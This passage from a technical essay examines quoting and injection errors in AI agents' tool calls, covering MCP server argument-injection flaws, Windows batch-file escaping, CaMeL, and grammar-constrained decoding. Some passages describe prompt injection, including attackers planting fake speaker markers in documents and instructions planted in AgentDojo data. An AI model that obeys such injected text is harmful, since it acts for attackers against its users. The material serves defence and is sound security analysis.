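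A larger group of tools has nothing to fix, because they are meant to run commands. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) counted 687 tools with shell access and no access controls on 640 MCP servers reachable over the internet. These tools also have schemas, but their main field is presumably a command string, in which case the schema doesn't prevent quoting errors inside it.

Shi and colleagues propose improving a flawed tool's description instead of changing its code. Their system, SpellSmith, adds warnings about dangerous values and makes the model review each call before sending it. Only one of 792 malicious prompts (0.13 percent) still succeeded. This is a striking result for a change of wording, and the method is useful when a maintainer is slow to publish a fix. However, it does little to prevent accidents. If a legitimate file name contains an ampersand and the tool pastes names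 into a shell command, the model can only refuse the name or send it and break the command. The server also remains open to any program that calls it without a model.

### Values that look like options

Suppose a typed tool searches a file for text by running `grep` with the argument vector `["grep", text, file]`, and a user wants to find `-1` in `log.txt`. `grep` receives both strings intact, but it reads `-1` as an option (show one line of context around each match), takes `log.txt` as the text to search for, and waits for input that never comes. `sort` misread the file name `-notes.txt` as options in the same way.

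Security researchers call this *argument injection* when an attacker causes it. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) describes a case in mcp-server-git. Two of its tools take the name of a *ref*, such as a branch, which identifies a point in a project's history. The tools passed the value straight to Git, which treated it as an option if it looked like one. One such option makes Git write its output to a file the caller chooses, so an attacker could overwrite files.

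He and colleagues count this flaw among their seven command injections and describe it as a way into a shell. NVD mentions no shell and classifies it as argument injection. The difference matters for the remedy, because replacing a shell with an argument vector would not have helped if the tool was already using an argument vector.

In mid-2025, git-mcp-server's developers removed the shell in version 2.1.5, which closed one flaw but left another open for more than a year. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) reported that three of the server's tools did not check refs for a leading dash, so a caller could make Git write files outside the repository. The advisory lists 2.1.5 among the affected versions.

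Many programs treat `--` as the end of the options. The search tool above works correctly as `["grep", "--", text, file]`, and the advisory on the starter kit recommends using `--` alongside `execFile`. In several Git commands, however, everything after `--` counts as a file name, so putting `--` before a branch name in `git checkout` tells Git to restore a file of that name.

The developers of mcp-server-git chose validation instead. The tool now rejects values that begin with a dash and uses Git to check that the rest identify a real point in the history. NVD gives 2025.12.17 as the repaired version, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated three days after publication, gives 2025.12.18. Rejecting these values rarely blocks legitimate input, since Git doesn't allow branch names that start with a dash. The same rule would be a poor choice for a search tool, because people search for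 negative numbers. The developer has to learn these rules for each program the tool starts.

### BatBadBut

Windows gives a new program all its arguments in one string, which the program splits itself, so an argument vector doesn't keep the values apart there. A programming language that offers argument vectors on Windows has to join the values into that string, with quotes and backslashes in the right places. This usually works because most programs split the string with the same standard routine.

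Windows runs *batch files* (scripts ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`) with its old shell, `cmd.exe`, which has its own parsing rules. In *CVE-2024-24576*, Albini (April 2024) announced that the programming language Rust had been escaping arguments for batch files incorrectly. Rust's developers had promised in the documentation that arguments would reach the new program unchanged and that no shell would evaluate them, but an attacker who controlled an argument to a batch file could run shell commands. RyotaK, the researcher who reported the flaw, called it BatBadBut.

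A notice by Snoke for CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, links to advisories about the same problem in PHP and the video downloader yt-dlp, as well as in Rust.

Rust's developers could not find an escaping method that was correct in every case, so they improved the escaping and made Rust return an error for any argument it could not escape safely.

The first repair was incomplete because Rust applied the special rules only if the program's name ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so a name with an extra full stop failed Rust's check but still started the batch file. This was another parser differential, since Rust and Windows interpreted the same file name differently. Albini (2024), in *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)*, rated this second flaw as low in severity because it needs unusual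 conditions. Rust 1.81.0 fixed it in September 2024.

Agents working on Windows often run batch files. For example, npm, the standard program for installing JavaScript packages, starts through one. `cmd.exe` also replaces a name between percent signs with the value of a variable, so a harmless argument such as "Add Python to %PATH%" can arrive with `%PATH%` replaced by a long list of folders if the programming language escapes it incorrectly. This error would not be visible in the tool's source code, which would show only a list of strings.

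### The tool call is text too

Before any of this can happen, a parser has to find the fields in the model's output. JSON marks the end of a string with a quote mark and escapes any quote marks inside it. Some models instead write their arguments between tags, and then the text can contain the closing tag. Take an invented format that marks a file's text with `<content>`, and an agent that is writing a note about news feeds, which use a tag of the same name:

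```
<content>End the entry with </content> as usual.</content>
```

A parser that stops at the first closing tag will save "End the entry with" and lose the rest. A parser that looks for the last closing tag gets this call right, but if the model makes two calls in one reply, the parser will save everything from the first opening tag to the last closing tag as one file. Writing `&lt;` for the inner `<` helps only if the parser converts it back. Otherwise the saved file contains `&lt;`.

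Model developers can avoid the ambiguity by reserving special tokens for the delimiters. A parser that reads token IDs can then distinguish a real delimiter from the same characters written in ordinary tokens. This distinction is lost once the server converts the tokens to text, because the two look identical.

The JSON test by Li and colleagues used a deliberately broken harness, so it doesn't show how often real tool-call parsers fail this way. Missing arguments do happen with real interfaces. Li and colleagues could inspect the raw tool calls of three models, and 19 of 1,848 calls contained no usable argument, though they don't attribute these to delimiters. A harness can at least detect an empty call and ask again, whereas a file cut off at the wrong tag looks complete.

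The opposite error can occur in the model's input. Maloyan and Namiot, cited by He et al., describe attackers who put the markers that separate speakers into a document, so that the model mistakes part of the document for a message. This is prompt injection, but it depends on the same weakness, a delimiter that data can imitate.

### Why agents still get a shell

Even if typed tools are safer, many developers have moved away from limiting agents to them, and some evidence supports that choice.

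A narrow tool does only what its developer foresaw. Its definition takes up space in the prompt whether or not the model uses it, and the model has to pass each result to the next tool. A shell user can count how often each name occurs in a file with `sort names.txt | uniq -c`. With separate typed tools for reading, sorting and counting, the model would have to copy the whole list from one call to the next, and could make mistakes.

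*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) is an early argument for having agents act through code. It compared 17 models that acted by writing Python, a method called CodeAct, with the same models writing JSON or plain-text actions. Success rates were up to 20 percent higher with Python. The models are long out of date, but the main reason for the result still applies, which is that code can use loops, conditions and variables to combine several tools in one step.

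In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published *Code Mode*, which converts MCP tools into functions that a model can call from a TypeScript program. Cloudflare reported that agents could handle more tools, and more complicated ones, in this form. It suggested the reason was that models have seen a lot of real TypeScript in training but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. In November Anthropic published *Code execution with MCP*, which gave an example of an agent that used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000 by loading tool definitions only when needed. The example did not show whether the agent also made fewer errors.

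*We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025), from the web hosting company Vercel, reports the most drastic change. Vercel's agent answered employees' questions about company data. The company replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with a shell, in which it could search files describing the data, and kept a tool for running SQL. The agent then answered five of five test questions, up from four, and its average time fell from 275 seconds to about 77. Five questions are too few to establish that it became more accurate, but the gain in speed is more convincing. Searching well-organised files also causes few quoting problems, since the agent mostly reads and rarely has to pass on text that is hard to quote.

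The small pilot by Li and colleagues had a similar result. On tasks chosen for their awkward text, models did worse with structured operations than with shell commands. Ten of the eleven failures with structured operations left a wrong result, and the other stopped with an error. But the pilot covered only 18 tasks and two models, and the models had presumably had much more practice with Bash than with an interface invented for the experiment.

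Yang and colleagues, however, found in *SWE-agent* (2024) that a model fixed more software bugs with purpose-built commands for viewing and editing files than with a plain shell. Members of the same group later released mini-SWE-agent, which has only Bash and does well with newer models, so the purpose-built commands may have helped partly because the models of 2024 were weaker. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Waldek Mastykarz of Microsoft on command-line programs for agents. It compared programs that take ordinary options with programs that take JSON, and shell escaping could reverse which kind was cheaper and more reliable. JSON inside a shell command needs two kinds of quoting at once.

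Much of this evidence favours code over many separate calls, and code doesn't have to mean Bash. In Cloudflare's design, the model could record its change with

```
await commit({message: "Rename `date` to `day`"})
```

TypeScript treats backticks and dollar signs inside double quotes as content. The model has to escape only double quotes, backslashes and line breaks, and if it misses one, the usual result is a syntax error before any part of the program runs. The program then passes the string to the tool as a value. This approach keeps most of the benefit of typed fields and lets the model combine tools freely. But the harness has to run programs the model writes, so it needs a sandbox that limits what they can reach, as both Cloudflare and Anthropic acknowledge.

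### CaMeL

The text of a program that calls typed tools can also serve as a template, with variables as the slots. This template is missing when a model writes whole commands. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a price list to the address in a customer's latest email. In CaMeL, a *privileged* model sees the request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

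```
email = get_latest_email("O'Brien")
address = extract(email, "the reply address")
send_file(to=address, file="prices.pdf")
```

An interpreter runs the plan. For the second line, it gives the email to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type. If the email contains instructions, the quarantined model may return a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan. The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these labels against a security policy before every tool call. A policy could require the user's approval before the agent sends a file to an address taken from an email.

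The customer's text never becomes part of the program, because the privileged model refers to it only by a variable name. Apostrophes and backticks in the email therefore can't change the plan's parse tree. But the model has to write O'Brien, which comes from the user's own request, into the first line as a correctly quoted Python string. CaMeL also doesn't control what happens inside `send_file`. If that tool pastes the address into a shell command, it has the same flaw as git-mcp-server before its repair.

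Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, bank payments and similar tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Better models may narrow that gap, but even a more capable privileged model couldn't plan for requests like "do what Anna asks in her email", because the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read.

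## Grammar-constrained decoding

CaMeL's interpreter can run a plan only if the privileged model writes valid code, and a typed tool can accept only calls that its parser can decode. Grammar-constrained decoding blocks every token that would violate a given grammar as the model writes, which guarantees valid syntax.

### Masking tokens

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server draws the next token according to those probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method in which an *incremental parser* reads the output so far before each draw and determines which tokens the grammar allows next. The server sets the probability of every other token to zero (*masking*) and scales up the rest so they add up to one.

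Let *L(G)* be the set of strings that the grammar *G* allows, *x* the output so far, and *p(t | x)* the model's probability for the token *t*. Let *V(s)* be 1 if at least one string in *L(G)* begins with *s*, and 0 otherwise. The masked probability of *t* is

q(t | x) = p(t | x) · V(xt) / Σᵤ p(u | x) · V(xu)

where the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. Suppose a model has written `ORDER BY day` and gives 50 percent to `DESC`, 30 percent to `LIMIT` and 20 percent to `ASC`. If the grammar requires a sort direction here, masking removes `LIMIT`, and the other two rise to 71 and 29 percent.

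Each decoding step keeps the output a valid prefix of a string in *L(G)*, the grammar's language, and the model may stop only when the output is a complete string in *L(G)*. If the output reaches a length limit first, it may be incomplete.

An ordinary parser can't compute *V*, because it only accepts or rejects complete strings. It would reject `SELECT id FROM`, although many valid queries start that way. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a parser for unfinished programs. To avoid checking the whole vocabulary at each step, its decoder draws a token, checks it, and draws again only if the token is invalid. This gives the same probabilities as checking every token. With a small model, the first draw was valid 99.4 percent of the time.

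### Tokens that cross boundaries

A model's tokens and a grammar's terminals divide text in different places. A single token such as `');` may end a string literal, close a parenthesis and end the statement, while a long keyword may take several tokens. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain that a decoder must work out how tokens line up with terminals to guarantee valid output. They found that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

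In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) give the example of the token `({`, whose two characters belong to pieces of code that their parser handles separately. Their decoder withdraws such a token and has the model write another that begins with the part that fitted and continues in a way the next piece allows. They note that an earlier method could accept a long token with a valid beginning and an invalid end. This mistake is easy to make with quote marks, because a token such as `'s` contains both an apostrophe and the letter after it.

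### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking allows any token that can lead to a valid string, however unlikely the model is to write one from there. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the problem this causes, using a grammar that allows only 17 strings: `00000` and the 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1.

Suppose a model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts only `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model is equally likely to write each of these 17 strings, so a decoder that preserves their relative probabilities should produce `00000` one time in 17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, since both digits can lead to a valid string. After a 0, the grammar allows only more zeros, so `00000` appears half the time.

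Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90 percent of its answers complied. When masking enforced the grammar, only 30 percent did.

The exact correction replaces *V* with a probability. Let *c(s)* be the chance that the model, continuing freely from *s*, would finish with a string in *L(G)*. Then

q*(t | x) = p(t | x) · c(xt) / Σᵤ p(u | x) · c(xu)

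In the example, *c* is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. A first digit of 0 therefore gets a probability of 1/17 and a first digit of 1 gets 16/17, as they should. But computing *c* exactly for a real model would mean considering every possible continuation.

Park and colleagues estimate *c* by sampling repeatedly and recording how much probability leads to invalid strings. Their method is slow because it needs many samples to approach the right distribution. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model once for each grammar to predict *c* from the parser's current state and the candidate token. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, their best versions came four to five times closer to the right one than masking did. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

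A third approach changes the language model. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. Across three tasks, it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than ordinary constrained decoding that always picks the most likely token.

Masking causes no distortion if the model would write only valid strings anyway, because it then removes nothing. It should therefore distort the output of better models less, at least in familiar languages. Describing the required format in the prompt also helps, and vLLM's *Structured Outputs* recommends doing so even when the server enforces the format.

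### Valid SQL, wrong query

Even a perfect decoder guarantees only that the output belongs to *L(G)*, not that it has the intended parse tree.

An injected query is usually valid SQL, since the database would otherwise reject it. The conditions `cardtype=2 OR 1=1` and `day > 2026-12-05`, where the date is unquoted, are both valid, so a decoder that enforced the whole SQL grammar would allow them. In Alata and Gimenez's terms, when a slot is for a whole statement, every string that fits it is expected.

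The full grammar would block `VALUES ('O'Brien');`, which is a syntax error. The database would also have rejected it, and the agent could then have tried again. Under the grammar, the model must instead continue from `'O'` in some valid way, so the database receives a query it will run.

### O'Brien in a one-slot grammar

A much smaller grammar gives stronger protection. This one allows a single query with one string literal:

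```
query → INSERT INTO customers (surname) VALUES ('text');
text  → nothing, or a piece followed by more text
piece → any character except an apostrophe
piece → ''
```

The words `text` and `piece` are nonterminals, and everything else in the first rule is fixed. The grammar determines the output through the opening quote, and then the model writes `O`.

A model that knows SQL well will now double the apostrophe, and the database will store O'Brien. Suppose instead that a weaker model writes one apostrophe and is about to continue with `Brien`. The grammar allows only two continuations here, a second apostrophe or the end of the literal. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

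| Next text | Model's probability | After masking | Stored surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Brien` | 97% | 0% | |
| `);` | 2% | 67% | O |
| `'` | 1% | 33% | O'Brien, if the model then writes `Brien` |

In two cases out of three, the database adds a customer called "O" and reports success. Without the grammar, the same mistake would nearly always have caused a syntax error. As with the first 0 in the binary example, the model chose a token that was valid at the time but left only unlikely continuations. Estimating *c* would help by lowering the probability of a single apostrophe from the start, since it rarely leads to a valid query here.

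The grammar also allows `OBrien` and `O’Brien` with a curly apostrophe. Both are valid strings with the right structure and the wrong surname.

The structural protection is still valuable because, whatever the model has read and however badly it reasons, it can only add one customer with some surname. It can't delete a table or write a second statement. But the grammar must match the database. By default, MySQL treats a backslash inside a string literal as an escape character, so a surname ending in a backslash would turn the closing quote into content. The grammar above would need another rule for MySQL.

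For this particular query, a bound parameter is better. It protects the structure equally well, and the model can write O'Brien with one apostrophe.

### Where a grammar helps

Grammars are more useful for the parts of a query that a program can't bind as parameters, such as column names and sort directions. A developer can list the permitted ones in the grammar, and the model can't write any others.

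The example grammar in vLLM's manual allows queries that select one of two columns from one of two tables, where one of the two columns equals 1 or 2. That makes 16 possible queries, few enough for a person to inspect them all. However, the accompanying prompt asks for the username and email from a table called `users`, and the grammar contains none of these names, so the model has to write a query that doesn't answer the request. The example is probably meant only to show the notation, but it also shows that a decoder can force a model to write a valid query even when the grammar can't express the one requested.

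Grammar constraints also work well for small command languages. A support agent might need only `show` and `close`, each followed by a ticket number. If the grammar allows only digits in that number, the model can't write metacharacters there, so it has nothing to escape and can't end the value early with a misplaced quote. The grammar doesn't prevent the model from closing the wrong ticket.

The most common use is for tool calls, where the grammar comes from the tool's schema. This prevents missing fields, invented field names and malformed JSON. An unescaped quote can still cut free text short, as it did O'Brien's surname. Suppose a model is writing the commit message `Rename "date" to "day"` and omits the backslash before the first inner quote. The JSON string then ends after `Rename`, and if the tool has no other fields, the model can do little under the grammar except close the object.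 The harness receives a valid call with a one-word message. The 16 models that Lee and Kang tested all wrote valid nested JSON, so such errors are probably rare.

### Constraints beyond syntax

Mündler and colleagues found that only about 6 percent of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by open-weight models were syntax errors. The rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that accepts only text. A context-free grammar generally can't express typing rules, because they depend on what the program declared earlier.

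A type-aware decoder tracks declarations. In one example, CodeLlama 34B was about to pass a number to a function that needs text. TypeScript's grammar allows this, but the decoder blocked it, and the model converted the number to text first.

They tested six models on 159 tasks from one programming benchmark and 384 from another. When the models wrote new programs or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75.3 and 52.1 percent on the two benchmarks. Perfectly enforcing syntax alone would have reduced them by 9.0 and 4.9 percent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5 percent in relative terms for new programs and 5.0 percent for translations, partly because most programs already compiled. It rose by 37 percent when the models had to repair a program that didn't compile.

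The decoder didn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constraints only to regenerate the rest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second attempt. Constraints also failed in a familiar way when the decoder blocked a method that didn't exist. CodeLlama chose a valid one instead, then kept adding method calls and never finished the program.

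Type constraints could prevent some accidental injections. A decoder with access to the types of a database's columns could block `day > 2026-12-05`, because the left side is a date and the right side is a number. It would not block the customer name "O", because that is a valid string.

Li, Rahili and Zhao at Netflix go further and guarantee that a program will run to the end without an error. They use sLua, a simplified and strictly typed version of Lua, and their decoder tracks which variables and functions exist at each point. In their demonstration, a model writes new abilities for video game characters, and no programmer can check the code before it runs. To make the guarantee, they had to restrict the language and design the game's functions carefully. The game won't crash, but an ability may still do something its description doesn't mention.

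### Constrained calls to web services

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested models on a task closer to an agent's work, writing JavaScript that calls a web service such as Slack or Google Calendar. These services publish machine-readable descriptions of their *endpoints* (the addresses a program can call) and the parameters each endpoint accepts. Maninger and colleagues automatically translated these descriptions into constraints.

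One study tested 24 open-weight models on 395 tasks. Each task had a version in which the model wrote the whole call and another in which it received the correct endpoint and wrote only the arguments.

| Average across models | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Whole call correct | 13% | 28% |
| Call correct, endpoint given | 26% | 57% |
| Nonexistent endpoint, whole call | 31% | 0% |
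| Nonexistent parameter, endpoint given | 39% | 0% |
| Code runs, whole call | 92% | 81% |
| Code runs, endpoint given | 98% | 85% |

The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same models. The models are also old, and current ones should do much better. GPT-4o got 58 percent of whole calls right without constraints. The best open-weight model reached 50 percent with constraints alone, and another reached 67 percent with constraints and a prompt that included documentation for the endpoints most likely to fit the task.

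The table still shows a clear difference between validity and correctness. Constraints eliminated every nonexistent endpoint and parameter, yet 72 percent of whole calls remained wrong. Some didn't run, and Maninger and colleagues suggest that distortion from masking may be one reason. The others ran but didn't make the requested call.

Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding unconditionally for this kind of code. That seems slightly too strong, because on a second set of 28 tasks taken from real projects, 6 of 23 models got fewer complete calls right with constraints than without. Their prototype also slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although a well-engineered decoder can add almost no delay.

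The constraints also had to recognise that an escaped quote mark doesn't end a string. During development, small gaps of this kind let through model output that should have been blocked. The final version included 125 test cases.

### What providers offer

In 2023 developers could not use grammar-constrained decoding with models such as OpenAI's, because the companies that ran them didn't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens. Now the companies do the masking on their own servers.

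OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends always switching on *strict mode*, which makes a tool call follow the tool's JSON schema. OpenAI also lets developers attach their own grammar to a tool that takes plain text. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a similar mode, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* covers ordinary replies. Google's *Structured outputs* covers JSON schemas for Gemini models. People who run open-weight models have more choice with the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. SGLang's *Structured outputs* describes SGLang's options.

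| System | Documented constraints |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | JSON schemas, regular expressions, context-free grammars |
| Anthropic | JSON schemas, with simple regular expressions for strings |
| Google | JSON schemas |
| vLLM | Lists of choices, regular expressions, JSON schemas, context-free grammars |
| SGLang | Regular expressions, JSON schemas, context-free grammars |

A *regular expression* is a compact pattern for text, such as "one or two digits followed by AM or PM".

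The guarantees have exceptions. According to Anthropic, a reply may not match the schema if Claude refuses the request or reaches the token limit. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, Claude may also return one with different capitalisation, without any error. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing such values. That works for topic labels, but on Linux `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are different files, so a tool that accepts a file name from a fixed list should check that the name matches the list exactly, including case.

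Anthropic's schemas also can't enforce a number's range or a string's length. Its programming libraries move those limits into the field's description, and some of the libraries check the reply afterwards. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, and the computer-use and browser-use tools don't accept strict mode.

### Why not constrain all of Bash?

A decoder grammar that allows any valid Bash command would be difficult to build and would prevent few of the accidents that matter, though OpenAI's support for custom grammars might suggest this approach.

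Context-free grammars can't express some of Bash's rules. A heredoc's last line has to repeat its marker, and no context-free grammar can require two arbitrary words to match. A developer could permit only a few fixed markers, but other rules depend on position. The word `if` starts a conditional at the beginning of a command and is ordinary text in `echo if`. OpenAI's decoder divides text into terminals before it applies the grammar's rules, always taking the longest match, so it can't use those rules to determine which meaning applies. OpenAI also rejects grammars that are too complex, and warns that a model can drift into long, repetitive output that is valid but wrong.

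The larger problem is that almost any sequence of words is a valid Bash command. A perfect Bash grammar would still allow `cat Meeting notes.txt`, `sort a > b.txt` and a commit message with backticks inside double quotes. It would also allow the word `set` in backticks, which caused the OpenClaw leak.

It would block unclosed quotes, but Bash already reports those. Blocking them can even make an error harder to understand:

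```
git commit -m 'It isn't done'
```

The third apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, so Bash rejects the line. A constrained model couldn't end the command there and might add a fourth apostrophe. Git would then receive the message "It isnt" and a separate argument, `done`, which it would treat as a file name. If no such file exists, Git reports an error, and the agent may start looking for the file.

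A grammar that allows only a few chosen commands avoids most of these problems. It could allow `git status`, `git diff` and `git commit -F message.txt`, with nothing else on the line. An editing tool would write the commit message to the file, so the grammar would need no slot for free text.

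## What the record of injection flaws shows

A grammar that allows only three Git commands prevents quoting errors because the model has nothing to quote. Software companies have taken similar choices away from human programmers, and have also tried training, code review and automatic escaping. The long record of injection flaws gives some idea of which of these methods worked.

### Injection in the rankings

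OWASP's Top Ten ranks the security risks of web applications and is separate from its list for language models. Injection ranked first in the 2017 edition, third in 2021 and fifth in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025).

Part of the fall in rank comes from changes elsewhere in the list. Invicti explains that the injection category has included cross-site scripting, which used to be separate, since 2021, so the ranks for 2017 and 2021 don't measure the same thing. Between 2021 and 2025, misconfiguration and supply chain failures moved ahead of cryptographic failures, injection and insecure design. Those three stayed in the same order, so injection could have dropped two places without becoming rarer.

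The data behind the ranking is also coarse. Contributors told OWASP how many applications they had tested, over 2.8 million in all, and how many had at least one flaw of each type. An application with 4,000 flaws of one type counts the same as one with four, so fixing most of an application's flaws doesn't affect the ranking. OWASP also warns that the data mostly reflects what automated tools can find, so it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners.

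MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness, and ranks the 25 most dangerous each year. The latest list, from December 2025, covers the weaknesses behind 39,080 records in the CVE database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that shell command injection is also in the top ten.

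The order changes a great deal if one counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of these, and MITRE ranks the weaknesses behind them separately:

| Weakness | Rank in the Top 25 | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top ten |
| Shell command injection | In the top ten | In the top four |
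| Code injection | 10 | 7 |

Only seven of the cross-site scripting flaws behind the 2025 list, and four of the SQL injection flaws, were in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Researchers report many flaws of both kinds, but attackers seem to get more use out of flaws that give them a shell.

Neither column shows how common a flaw is per program or per line of code. The number of CVE records grows when people write more software and when they search it harder for flaws, and OWASP notes that injection is one of the categories testers check most. The databases also record only security flaws, so most accidents never reach them. If a customer complains that a shop's registration form fails on the apostrophe in "O'Brien", the programmer who fixes the form has no reason to request a CVE number.

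The rankings show that injection flaws have persisted for a long time, but finding out which remedies reduce them requires figures from the same programs before and after a remedy is applied.

### Twenty years of advice

In March 2024, CISA (2024) and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate SQL injection. Attackers had recently used such flaws in a file transfer program, affecting thousands of organisations. The agencies noted that the flaw and its remedies had been well documented for two decades. That July, they published a similar alert about shell command injection. Programmers had safe alternatives in both cases, and the one for shell commands, passing arguments as a vector, is older than the web.

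In August 2026, CISA published another review, covering two years of exploited flaws. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most break-ins during that time came from criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws and used no advanced techniques. In CISA's catalogue, 41.5 percent of entries belonged to "stubborn weaknesses", types that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the same percentage for weaknesses that people already called "unforgivable" nearly twenty years ago. By Zorz's account, the stubborn weaknesses also include several kinds of memory error, so the figure can't be the share due to injection.

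CISA blames the persistence of these flaws on the culture of software companies. Christoph Kern of Google argues instead, in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), that the usual advice is too hard to follow consistently. A large web application can have hundreds of places where a value enters a page or a script, and one omission is enough to create a flaw. Programmers also lack information. For example, someone who writes the code that displays a customer's name may not know whether the code that stored the name had already escaped it.

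The QuoteBench results fit Kern's explanation better than they fit carelessness. The strongest models quoted very well when they knew which parsers would read their command, but failed most of the time when the harness added a parser they had not been told about. If carelessness were the main cause of injection flaws, a model that knows the rules and applies them diligently should nearly solve the problem. If Kern is right, the model faces the same odds as a good programmer and lacks the same information.

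Even a very low error rate makes at least one mistake likely in a program with 1,000 hand-quoted values, just as it does for an agent that runs 1,000 commands.

### Queries that will not compile

Most database libraries accept a query as an ordinary string. In 2013 Google set out to change this for its own large databases, as it describes in a 2024 overview of its security commitments. The redesigned functions accept only values of a special type, `TrustedSqlString`. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, explains that a program builds such a value from text in its own source code and has to supply everything else as bound parameters. In simplified form, a programmer might try either of these lines:

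```
query.append("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE surname = ?")
query.append("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

The compiler accepts the first line and rejects the second because the second contains a variable, whatever the customers' names are. The build therefore fails as soon as someone writes the flaw, which would normally stay hidden until a customer with an apostrophe in their name, such as O'Brien, placed an order.

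Inspecting the finished query would not work as well, because a query's safety depends on where its parts came from. The special type records this, but as Kern points out, an ordinary string does not.

Some programs still need the old functions. Google's build system blocks these functions by default, and security experts must approve the code before a developer gets an exception. Developers rarely need one, because the experts also provide safe functions for nearly everything an application does.

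Google treats web pages in a similar way. *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), also by Kern, describes templates that choose the right escaping for each slot and don't let developers switch it off. Some text is supposed to contain markup, such as a profile in which users may write in bold, and escaping it would display the tags. The application sends such a profile through a sanitizer, which returns a value of type `SafeHtml`, and the template inserts values of that type unchanged. Ordinary application code can't create a `SafeHtml` value directly, so a reviewer can check whether profiles are safe by reading only the sanitizer.

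Scripts can also change a page after it has loaded, which template systems handle poorly. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021) describes how a large organisation replaced the browser functions that cause such flaws with safe equivalents. Google also proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, under which the browser does not parse ordinary strings as HTML in places where this is dangerous. The browser checks this while the page is running, so the check also covers code that the compiler missed.

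### Before and after

Google has published several sets of figures on these changes:

| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Securing the Tangled Web* | Cross-site scripting bugs in one large application, fully converted | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| *Securing the Tangled Web* | The same in another, partly converted | 21 | 9 |
| *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* | Cross-site scripting flaws | Tens a year in each large application | Low single digits across all applications on the new frameworks |
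| Google | Cross-site scripting flaws in core products | No count given | 90 percent fewer over a decade |
| Kern | Reported SQL injection flaws in hundreds of applications | No count given | None in more than a decade |

All these numbers come from Google, and Kern helped develop the method. *Securing the Tangled Web* calls its own counts anecdotal, since the size of a program and the training of its developers also affect how many bugs people find. There was no comparison group of similar applications that kept the old functions.

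Still, the evidence is quite good. Bugs fell by 87 percent in the application that had finished converting and by 57 percent in the one that hadn't, as one would expect if the conversion was responsible, although two applications are too few to establish a trend. Google pays outsiders who report flaws, so a decade without a report of SQL injection is stronger evidence than it would be at a company where nobody was looking. The mechanism is also plain, since code with the flaw doesn't compile. The size of the improvement for SQL injection is unknown because there is no "before" figure, but SQL injection still ranked third in MITRE's Top 25 in 2023, ten years after Google began its redesign.

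Some cross-site scripting remained, partly because of old components that Google had exempted from the new rules. A bug in a sanitizer or a template system could cause more. Kern adds in the 2014 article that programmers can get around the types with certain language features, and that a few rare kinds of cross-site scripting need other defences.

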